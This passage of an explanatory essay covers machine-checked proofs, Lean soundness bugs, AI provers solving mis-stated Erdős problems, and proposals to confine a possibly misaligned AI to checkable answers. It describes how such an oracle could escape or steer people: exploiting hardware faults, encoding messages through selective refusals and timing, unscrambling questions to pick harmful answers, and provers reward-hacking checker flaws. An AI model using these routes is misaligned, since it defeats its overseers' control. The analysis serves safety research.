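would let the server switch between menu items according to b. If the menu had two items, newest first and oldest first, each request could reveal one bit about the boss's mail.

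Even a single choice can leak information if the system has access to a secret when it makes the choice. A choice between two message orders leaks at most one bit, but a compiler may have thousands of free choices in one program. Chlipala mentions a compiler that serves many customers and could reveal one customer's code to another through such choices. The system therefore has to choose before it has access to any secrets, or use only public information, as Conoly and colleagues require for memory addresses.

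Nobody has to list the email server's menu by hand, because the rule "depends only on e" defines it. But the rule guarantees only secrecy. A server that always deletes the employee's oldest message also follows it, so whoever writes the menu still has to specify what else a safe server must do. Chlipala imagines a menu whose items all respect human rights but design future factories in very different ways. The post does not explain how anyone would recognize such items, and there is no accepted formula for human rights comparable to noninterference.

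Whoever writes the menu also has to decide what counts as a behaviour. If the menu's items specify only the order of messages, the server can still leak secrets through its response time. If they also specify response time, it can leak secrets through its schedule of memory writes. The hardened door opener would qualify for a constant-time menu under three of the timing models and fail under the other three. Before Spectre became public, few people writing such a menu would have thought to include what a processor loads into its cache after a wrong prediction.

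## Machine-checked proofs and verified software

Conoly and colleagues checked their compiler proof with a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. Mathematicians also use proof assistants to check theorems. Two of the best known are Lean and Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025. Proof assistants are the strictest kind of checker, but a false result can still get through if the statement is wrong or the checker has a bug, and a verified program can still fail in code that the theorem doesn't cover.

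### How a proof assistant works

Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation S, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m).

The statement "0 + n = n for every n" is not one of these rules, so it needs a proof. For n = 0, the rule on the left gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + n = n for some n, then the other rule gives 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n) = S(n), so the statement also holds for the next number. By induction, it holds for every n.

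A person or an AI model writes short commands, and Lean's front end expands them into a complete proof. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that proof. Neither the model nor the front end has to be reliable, because the kernel should reject any proof with a bad step.

The kernel also accepts *axioms*, which an audit by the Ethereum Foundation describes as propositions that need no proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as with 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, picks an element from any nonempty collection. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which would expose a solver that assumed what it had to prove. Rute (2025), who works on AI for theorem proving, wrote in an online discussion that each added axiom makes a proof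 twice as hard to trust.

The most serious kind of failure is a *soundness bug*, which lets the kernel accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so someone who can prove it can prove any statement, true or false. Users can recheck a proof with an independently written kernel, such as nanoda, Chris Bailey's checker for Lean proofs.

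### Erdős problems that came out too easy

According to *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, a proof assistant cannot guarantee that a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. This has become an everyday problem because AI provers now attempt large collections of open questions that people have translated into Lean.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave one such question to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic. It was number 124 on a website that lists the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Take several different whole numbers d₁, …, d_r, all at least 3, with

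1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(d_r − 1) ≥ 1.

The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the dᵢ, using each power of each dᵢ at most once. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1. Aristotle proved that the answer is yes and checked the proof in Lean.

The formal statement allowed the power d⁰ = 1, which makes the problem much easier. List all the powers in order of size. A known result, Brown's criterion, guarantees that every positive number is a sum of terms from the list if the list starts with 1 and each term M is at most 1 more than the sum of the terms before it. For each d, the earlier terms are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the last power before some dᵏ ≥ M. Their sum is

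(dᵏ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (M − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the dᵢ gives at least M − 1, because the fractions add up to at least 1. Therefore, the criterion always holds.

Without the 1s, the argument fails at the start of the list. With 3, 4 and 7, the smallest available number is 3, so 1 and 2 can't be made. The answer can even be no, as it is for 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. These numbers satisfy the condition on fractions, but all their powers other than 1 are multiples of 3, so all the sums are too. In 1996 Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked the harder question, which leaves out the 1s and requires that the dᵢ have no common factor. Erdős dropped the condition on common factors when he repeated the question in 1997, and his wording doesn't make clear whether he meant to allow the 1s. Aristotle solved the version it was given, which allows them, and nobody had noticed how easy that version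 was.

Problem 728 had a similar gap. It asks for infinitely many a, b and n, with a and b at least some fixed fraction ε of n, such that

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. If b = n, both sides of the division are a! · n!, so the condition always holds. Mathematicians on the website worked out that Erdős must have meant to keep a and b below (1 − ε)n. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle proved that version in January 2026.

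A prover working through a long list of formal statements will tend to solve the mis-stated ones first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are easy only because they are mis-stated, and a prover solves all 50 along with 10 of the others. Five out of six of its successes are then worthless. A stronger prover that solves 500 of the others would have the same 50 among 550 successes, or about 9%. As provers improve, such cases should therefore become a smaller share of announced results, even if nobody corrects the statements.

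### Challenge files and Comparator

A solver can also change what a correct statement means. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line file in which Lean appears to prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The first line redefines + on the natural numbers as multiplication, so the theorem actually states that 1 × 0 = 0. The file compiled, passed an extra checking tool and listed no suspicious axioms. When Rute printed the theorem in Lean, it still looked like 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's kernel had correctly checked a true statement about multiplication.

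*Comparator*, a tool for Lean, catches this. The person who wants the proof writes a *challenge file*, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The solver supplies a *solution file* with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits how their code can affect the rest of the computer, and exports the results as plain data. It then checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. In Rute's example, the two files would define + differently, so Comparator would reject the solution.

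The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles. Without it, a hostile solution could rewrite the challenge file, much as GenProg deleted the file of right answers. For the same reason, Comparator's guarantee doesn't apply if the user has compiled the solution beforehand. The guarantee also depends on the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware and the kernel.

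In December 2025 Rute wasn't sure that anyone used Comparator. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof. Anthropic used it to check Claude's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. The statement fits on one line: for n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. A mathematician can check that line and its few definitions without reading the proof. A theorem in a more abstract field may depend on hundreds of definitions, each of which could contain a mistake.

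Some challenges also ask the solver to fill in a definition. Suppose the challenge is to replace the blank in

Riemann hypothesis ↔ ____

with "true" or "false" and prove the result. A solver can write "Riemann hypothesis" in the blank, and the proof is then trivial. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation tells users to have someone check every such definition. Comparator would also have accepted Aristotle's proof of problem 124, because the easy statement would have been in the challenge file. An AI model could draft challenge files from a solver's own work, but then a mistake or a trick in the solution could end up in the file that is supposed to catch it.

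### Proofs of False

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to search for soundness bugs. The search found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in the official Lean kernel.

In July Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, ended Lean's good record by finding a way to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. The bug did not affect Comparator, and exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Lean's release notes (2026) point out that such code already had cruder ways to cheat.

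Later that month, a bug came to light that let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture pass both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", produced with AI assistance, on July 25. Kumar knew that it relied on a bug and published it while launching a company that uses a formally verified proof checker. The AI had not tried to pass off a false proof on its own initiative.

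In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains that the bug was in how the kernel handles nested data types. A type is *nested* when its definition places it inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a value together with a list of smaller trees. To handle this definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type in place of "list of trees". If the outer type has a parameter that its contents never mention, that parameter disappears from the auxiliary type. The kernel then never checked what the user had supplied for that parameter, so a proof could include an invalid expression and use it to derive `False`. Lean's front end does check the parameter, but a program inside the proof file can send a definition straight to the kernel.

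The official kernel never checked the invalid expression in Kumar's proof. Nanoda did, but the older version had an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one field from a record. The invalid expression was of that kind, so nanoda accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan, a researcher in software verification, reduced the proof to a small proof of `False` on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after the report.

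De Moura argues that independent kernels still work as a safeguard if users keep them up to date, because Kumar's proof needed a different bug in each of two kernels, and one of those bugs had already been fixed. That seems right for this proof, but the amount of protection depends on where bad proofs come from. If two kernels each wrongly accept one random bad proof in a million, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a trillion. Someone deliberately looking for bugs can search each kernel separately. That takes about twice the work of finding a bug in one kernel, rather than a million times as much, plus the effort of fitting both bugs into one proof.

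The kernels also have to be independent of each other. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same Collatz bug because its code for data types was ported from the official kernel.

Later tests give a clearer case of errors that would almost never happen by chance. To save time, Lean's kernel stores which expressions it has found to be equal, indexed by a short number, called a hash, calculated from each expression. Different expressions can occasionally have the same hash, which is called a collision. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a definition built to cause collisions, which make the kernel treat a proposition as the type with the two values "true" and "false". In Lean, all proofs of one proposition are equal, so "true" equals "false" and any statement can be proved. If the hashes differ, the kernel rejects the definition. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains another definition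 that depends on collisions. Version 4.33.0 of the official kernel accepted both definitions, while kernels with an independent implementation of the relevant step rejected them.

Both bugs were already in version 4.28.0, from early 2026, so they may well have been present when Stérin's search found nothing. The same caution applies to the reassuring search for errors in Alive2. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a 2026 post on Machine Logic.

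### Proof by running code

Some proofs require a long calculation, and Lean's kernel is slow at arithmetic. Lean therefore has an option called native evaluation, which compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer as an axiom. Anyone relying on the proof must then also trust the compiler and the compiled code.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploits a mismatch in Lean between a function's logical definition and its compiled version. The function extracts part of a string. If a program requests one byte at an extremely high position, the logical definition gives an empty string, because there is nothing there, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore be used to prove both that the result was empty and that it was not, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction in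 a few lines. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review tool.

This was not a kernel bug, and the extra axiom appears when a user asks Lean to list them. The checks available to a careful user catch different things:

| Flaw | Axiom list | Comparator with Lean's kernel | Comparator with an up-to-date independent kernel as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native evaluation gives a wrong answer | catches | catches | catches |
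| The solution redefines + | misses | catches | catches |
| The bug behind the Collatz proof | misses | missed until the fix | catches |
| The challenge file states an easier problem | misses | misses | misses |

Developers often train AI provers with reinforcement learning and reward every proof that Lean accepts, so the provers could learn to exploit such flaws, as the models that wrote GPU kernels did. Rute mentions a subtle case from 2025 in which Lean accepted bad proofs from a DeepSeek model.

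### Bugs at the edges of verified software

A proof about software usually covers only part of what runs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified systems that each run across several networked computers. It found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The bugs came from false assumptions about the rest of the system, not from mistakes in the verified protocols. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the layer that reads files and network messages. These boundaries are small compared with the whole trusted base, so they are a good place to concentrate testing. The researchers built a tool to test them, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

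A case from April 2026 has the same pattern. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. In simplified form, one of its main theorems is

∀ data smaller than 1 GB: decompress(compress(data)) = data.

On its own, this theorem is a loose specification. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything, though lean-zip's other proofs also cover the compression format. The theorem also applies only to files that the library compressed itself, which are not the kind an attacker would send.

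In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran the program on about 106 million generated inputs over roughly 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code and described the program in its report as one of the most memory-safe it had analysed.

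It did find two bugs elsewhere. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data inside it, and the code that reads the header, about which nobody had proved anything, used that size without checking it. If the header of a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes, the program would run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23 and the program tries to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space. The overflow is similar to the one in Bloch's binary search. The bug affected compiled programs in every version of Lean up to that time, but it did not affect the kernel's checking of proofs.

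The title of Gopinathan's post makes the result sound worse than it was. The verified code withstood an attack that usually finds memory errors in programs of this kind. Gopinathan compares this result with earlier random testing of C compilers, which found bugs in the unverified front end of the verified compiler CompCert but none in its verified optimizations.

### Crash-freedom for 123 libraries

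Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, describes the largest project so far. Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Formal verification has usually taken experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

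The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for many open-source libraries. Claude turned the question "does it crash on these inputs?" into a theorem:

∀ inputs under 64 MB: the test program exits normally.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives most of the conditions in the table below. The right column follows from those conditions.

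| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs that call the libraries | Other functions, and other ways of calling the same ones |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs with a single thread | Errors that arise when several threads interact |
| Code compiled for RISC-V processors | The different machine code that most PCs and phones run |
| A model of the processor and of Linux | Any difference between the model and a real machine |
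| No crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Wrong answers, and secrets that leak through timing |

Within these limits the result is valuable, because attackers often exploit memory errors. Since the proof is about the compiled code, it also doesn't require trusting the compiler. If the compiler introduced a memory error, the proof would fail.

But a library that did nothing would also satisfy the property. This matters little for the libraries' existing code, which people wrote to do a job, but it matters more for Claude's fixes, because removing the feature that contains a bug also stops the crash, as it did in many of GenProg's patches. The theorem would hold for either kind of patch, so the library's ordinary tests and its maintainers have to tell such a patch from a good one. The proofs are written in Rocq, so they also depend on its kernel, in which Stérin's search had found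 seven bugs that March.

The restriction to RISC-V is starting to loosen. On October 30, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86, the instruction set of most PCs. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 believe it is the first published proof of its kind. Leip notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

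Keles thinks people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program someone has proved. A bug report is easy to judge because anyone can run the failing input. A claim of verification is harder to judge because it covers every input, and a mistake in a definition, a model or the prover can undermine all of it. Readers used to rely on the researchers' reputations, since they had spent years on each system, and on other experts who studied and built on the work. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "verified" software a thousandfold, to far more than those experts can examine.

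The Ethereum Foundation's audit is the kind of review that Keles wants. It examined a claim of formal verification for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The developers' announcement had listed the usual assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel and of their translation of the RISC-V specification, along with some less usual ones. They had proved statements about separate components, but they assumed that the mechanism connecting those components was correct, that memory behaved consistently, and that certain lookup tables held the right values. The auditors then listed the assumptions and proved statements in the published code, starting with the axioms.

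## Proposals to ask AI only for answers that can be checked

Some writers on AI safety propose using checkers to get useful work from a very capable AI system that may have harmful aims. People would give the system only problems whose answers a checker can confirm, and would keep only the confirmed answers. Such a system is one kind of *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, describe oracles in general as appealing because they affect the world only through their users, and so might be useful before anyone knows how to give an AI system good values. But a clever oracle might manipulate the user through its answers.

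### Questions with one right answer

*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, an online post, describes two dangers. The first is that an AI system might escape its permitted outputs, for example by exploiting a hardware fault to change another program's memory. The post treats this as an extremely hard but familiar kind of security problem. The second is that the system might do harm with a permitted output, for example by answering "yes" when people ask whether it is safe to give it more power. This is possible only if the system has *slack*, meaning there are several answers it could give without being caught. The post therefore proposes asking only questions that have one right answer and for which people can tell if the system is lying.

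Factoring is an example. The only way to write 8,633 as a product of primes is 89 × 97. Finding the prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits is very hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them and testing that each is prime. The factors are a *certificate*, data that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Is there a route through these cities shorter than 1,000 km?" is in NP because the route is a certificate. In the related class FNP, a "yes" answer must include the certificate. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it, so a system that solved one NP-complete problem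 could be used to solve every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no fast method solves every case of an NP-complete problem. The post replies that this limit applies to every AI system, and that many useful cases may still be easy enough to solve.

The post's more cautious design is an oracle for theorems. The AI system produces a proof, a disproof or nothing. A checker examines the result and reveals only "proved", "disproved" or "gave up", never the proof itself. If the axioms are consistent, a statement can't have both a proof and a disproof, so the system can choose only between the right answer and giving up. People shut the system down if it gives up more than 1% of the time.

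That rule leaves the system more freedom than it seems to. If the system could answer all of 1,000 questions but gives up on ten, it can choose those ten in about 2.6 × 10^23 ways, enough to encode 77 yes-or-no choices or a sixteen-letter message. The post accepts this risk but objects that running a superhuman AI system to get one bit at a time would be too inefficient to compete with less careful designs.

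The other design therefore releases the whole certificate. But most useful problems have many acceptable answers. In the post's example, someone requests a sorting program with a proof that it sorts correctly, and the system could return a program that sorts the list and also starts a nuclear war.

### Scrambling the question

An FNP-complete problem that always has a single answer would be ideal, but the post doesn't offer one. It instead suggests disguising the question so that the AI system can't tell what effect its answer will have.

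The post's example is finding a matching between two graphs, which are networks of nodes and links. The post calls this problem graph homomorphism but defines it as finding a one-to-one matching that preserves both links and missing links, which is graph *isomorphism*. A homomorphism only has to preserve links and can map several nodes to the same node. Deciding whether a homomorphism exists is NP-complete, but nobody has shown that graph isomorphism is. So an AI system that solved the problem as the post defines it might not be able to solve other NP problems.

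The idea still works for the NP-complete problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once. People rename the towns at random before showing the map to the AI system. The system returns a trip in the new names, and people translate it back.

Suppose the map has a ring of five towns, each joined to the next, and a sixth town in the middle with a road to each of the five. Each of the five possible round trips leaves out one ring road and goes through the middle town instead. The AI system can recognize the middle town, because it has five roads, but the ring towns all look alike. Whichever trip the system picks, the translation is equally likely to be any of the five, even if the system knows the original map.

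Suppose a road is added between two ring towns that have one other town between them. The town between them becomes the only one with three roads that all lead to better-connected towns, so the system can recognize it under any name and decide whether the trip uses the road from there to the middle. Renaming randomizes the system's choice only among answers that a symmetry of the map can swap. A problem that encodes a computer program and a proof would probably have very little symmetry.

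The post describes a similar failure, in which the AI system notices that many questions contain the same large pattern, decodes it as the text of Wikipedia, and finds an article about a test problem that people often give the system. When it receives that problem, it works out how people scrambled it and picks an answer that does harm once translated. The post doesn't establish how likely this is. It assumes a system that has learned only from scrambled problems, whereas today's language models learn from human text before anyone asks them anything. A commenter on the post adds that scrambling a question achieves little if the system knows enough about the world to predict the question.

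### The oracle whose proofs nobody sees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a dialogue about the most restricted oracle. Alice thinks question-answering systems are much safer than systems that act, and Bob keeps finding flaws in her designs. When she puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, he answers that it could manipulate the people who read its messages. When she limits it to a few bits, he points out that it can also choose when to send them. She then suggests asking it which of two policies is better, and he replies that the computer could steer the future toward another hostile AI system.

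Alice's final proposal is an oracle that tries to prove theorems people have chosen in advance, from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might be safe but thinks it is useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He says MIRI's researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they want, and seldom need to know whether a particular one is true. An oracle that could suggest theorems or designs would help more, but it would again have a rich channel for influencing people.

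Bob calls the oracle "useless" in the sense that it would not stop someone else from building a dangerous AI system. People could agree to build only provability oracles, but if they were able to keep such an agreement, they would already have solved much of the problem.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* replies to the more general view that theorem provers would not help with AI safety at all. It lists 20 uses, including encryption that resists quantum computers, better AI chips and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". Its oracle can do far more than Alice's: it accepts an informal problem, translates it into formal language, finds objects with a requested property and explains the proof. Commenters objected that hardly anyone could state most of these problems formally, and that doing so would take more than a theorem prover. The list's author estimated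 that only two or three of the uses were practical with systems likely to exist before superintelligence.

### One bit compared with the proofs of 2026

AI systems have since answered Alice's sample question. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day it had passed Lean's kernel and an independent one. Rubinstein's readable guide was still incomplete on November 22. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proved none of them outright. For a short time, mathematicians were a little like Alice, with a reliable "yes" and not much understanding. But they still had the files, and five days after the announcement Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version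 of about 76,000 lines, which they could not have done if someone had destroyed the original.

As Bob predicted, the result has no obvious bearing on AI safety. Some other results from 2026 matter outside mathematics, but people needed more than a one-bit answer to use them properly. In November Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on mathematical problems related to current encryption standards. A bare "yes, such an attack exists" would have been alarming. The Cryptography Incident Review Group had the algorithm, so it could estimate how many quantum operations the attack would need. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number at far more than 2^1000 for even the smallest standard keys, and recommends continuing to adopt the standards while developing more varied alternatives.

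Similarly, in October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which puts a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a standard NP-complete problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the details of the model's algorithm that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

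Hiding the proof also makes it harder to notice a badly stated theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about Lean verifying a different theorem from the one people intended. A suspiciously short proof can reveal such a mistake, as it might for the version of Erdős problem 124 that allowed the number 1, but someone who receives only a single bit can't see how long the proof is.

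A one-bit answer is most useful when the question is about something people already have, as with Anthropic's no-crash proofs. If a library needs no changes, its users benefit from knowing that it can't crash on a given range of inputs, and they don't need to read the proof. But Claude also had to repair some of the libraries, and a one-bit oracle could not have supplied the repairs.

The objection that one bit per run is too inefficient has weakened. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding its solutions at roughly $2,000, excluding writing them up and formalizing them. Bob's argument still holds by his own standard, since none of these results would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system. But "useless" now seems too strong for an oracle that could show people which of their programs are free of crashes. The proof-oracle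 list was right that provers would be useful, though the achievements of 2026 came from systems whose proofs and algorithms people could read.

### Demanding the first answer in dictionary order

Simon Fischer (2022), in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, looks for a way to release whole answers without giving the AI system a choice. His goal is a *pivotal act*, which would prevent others from building dangerous AI. He proposes asking for the shortest certificate and, if several are equally short, the first in dictionary order, so that only one answer qualifies. But it is hard to check whether an earlier certificate exists, so the AI system also has to prove that none does.

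Fischer's solution is an *interactive proof*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier that can make random choices. For example, suppose the AI system claims that two maps of towns are really different, so that no renaming of towns turns one into the other. There may be no short certificate for this, but the verifier can test the claim by secretly picking one of the maps with a coin toss, renaming its towns at random and asking the prover which map it was. If the maps really differ, a capable enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from names, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

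The theorem IP = PSPACE shows how far this method extends. The problems for which an interactive proof can convince a polynomial-time verifier (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). Searching through all possible certificates in order takes a very long time but little memory, so an interactive proof can establish which valid certificate comes first.

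The verifier can find that certificate through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the shortest valid certificates are the four-bit strings 0110, 1010 and 1011.

| Question | Answer, with proof | Start of the first certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Does any valid certificate start with 0? | yes | 0 |
| Does any start with 00? | no | 01 |
| Does any start with 010? | no | 011 |
| Is 0110 valid? | yes | 0110 |

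The AI system can prove each "yes" with any suitable certificate, which the verifier then discards. Each "no" needs an interactive proof. People then get 0110, and the system could not have given them 1010 or 1011 instead.

This may require far more work from the AI system than finding an answer. Fischer acknowledges that he doesn't know how much extra work the prover has to do, but the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis suggest it could be enormous. The Lean proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, and proving that no shorter proof exists would be a separate task.

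Fischer notes that an algorithm could be the unique answer and still be unsafe for ordinary reasons, even though the AI system did not pick it maliciously. Asking for the shortest program also brings back the pressure to minimize program length, so the answer would probably leave out any security check that the specification doesn't require.

### Refusal and timing

The AI system can still choose whether and when to answer. Fischer's remedy for timing is to set a deadline, release every answer only then, and count any later answer as a refusal.

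He calls refusal a "potentially fatal obstacle". People can't tell whether the system failed to solve a problem or chose not to. If engineers request ten designs and build whichever they receive, a system that could solve all ten can choose which of 2^10 = 1,024 combinations gets built. Even if each design were the only permitted answer to its question, the system would still decide what the engineers build. Over a longer period, it could use refusals to lead people from one line of research to another.

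Fischer suggests running several AI systems on problems of varying difficulty and dropping any that seem to hold back. This requires people to judge how hard each problem is. People could also commit in advance to a plan that specifies which question follows each response, so that a refusal could lead only to questions already in the plan. But they would have to write a plan good enough to achieve something important.

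### A random restriction

Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) proposes a method for tasks where many answers can pass the checker. S is the set of answers that pass, and D is the set of dangerous answers in S. Fischer expects D to be far smaller than S because a dangerous answer has to serve a hidden aim as well as the stated task. People then add a random rule that each possible answer has a one-in-m chance of meeting. If m is much larger than |D|, the number of dangerous answers, but much smaller than |S|, the rule will probably exclude every dangerous answer and still leave plenty of others.

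One way to build the rule is to write each answer as a string of bits and pick a random set of positions. A coin toss then decides whether the number of 1s in those positions must be odd or even. Half of all possible strings meet this condition. With 27 such independent conditions, m is 2^27, or about 134 million.

Fischer's proof requires that any two different answers meet the rule independently of each other, as they do here. Each dangerous answer survives with probability 1/m, so adding up these chances gives

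P(a dangerous answer survives) ≤ |D|/m.

The number of answers from S that survive has an average of |S|/m. Its variance, which measures how far it tends to stray from that average, is slightly smaller than |S|/m. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average, then gives

P(no answer survives) < m/|S|.

Suppose a trillion answers pass the checker and 1,000 of them are dangerous.

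| m | Average number of answers left | Chance that a dangerous one is left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 100 million | at most 10% | under 0.000001% |
| 10^6 | 1 million | at most 0.1% | under 0.0001% |
| 10^8 | 10,000 | at most 0.001% | under 0.01% |
| 10^10 | 100 | at most 0.00001% | under 1% |

With m = 10^8, the AI system can still choose among about 10,000 answers, but the chance that any of them is dangerous is tiny. The method requires no assumptions about the system's aims or abilities. People only have to draw the rule at random after the set of dangerous answers is fixed, then check that the system's answer meets the rule.

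Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used the same kind of random condition in the 1980s for a different purpose. Their isolation theorem shows how to cut a large set of answers down to exactly one with reasonable probability. If m is twice |S|, the chance that exactly one answer survives is at least a quarter. |S| is unknown, so they choose the number of conditions at random and try repeatedly. So for a computer that can use randomness, NP problems with at most one answer are essentially as hard as NP problems in general. This comes close to the goal of *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, which was to find a broadly useful problem with a single answer.

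Fischer keeps m well below |S| because he wants an answer on nearly every attempt and doesn't mind if several survive. When m is about equal to |S|, roughly one random member of S survives. Fischer compares this to a *quantilizer*, a system that picks at random from the best options instead of taking the single best. Picking at random also doesn't favor short programs, whereas taking the first certificate in dictionary order does.

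Choosing m is difficult because nobody knows |S| or |D|. Fischer suggests estimating |S| from easier problems with known solutions, but admits he doesn't know exactly how to choose m in practice. If the AI system gives no answer, people may be tempted to relax the rule. Suppose they start at m = 10^8 and divide m by ten after each refusal. After five refusals m is 1,000, and on average one dangerous answer remains. A system aiming to give a dangerous answer could refuse until then. Fischer suggests comparing several systems to catch this, but concedes that the comparison would fail if all sufficiently capable systems followed the same strategy.

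The count of dangerous answers also has to include trivial variations. If the answer is a program that can contain a comment, varying 27 bits of the comment produces 134 million versions of one dangerous program, and about one of them will meet a rule with m = 134 million. The harmless programs multiply in the same way, so a larger m could still work in principle, but anyone who estimated |D| by counting different dangerous ideas would set m far too low. Requiring a standard format without comments would remove some of this freedom.

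### Answers that are unsafe by omission

In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that dangerous answers are not rare. Gwern argued that security takes deliberate effort, so most plans that never mention it are insecure. In his example, people ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan uses rented computers and a database, and the reviewers find nothing malicious in it, but it doesn't tell anyone to change the database's default password. Within hours strangers copy the database and the oracle itself, and they soon remove the oracle's safety training. The oracle produced what people asked for, with no hidden aim, but they had not asked for a secure plan.

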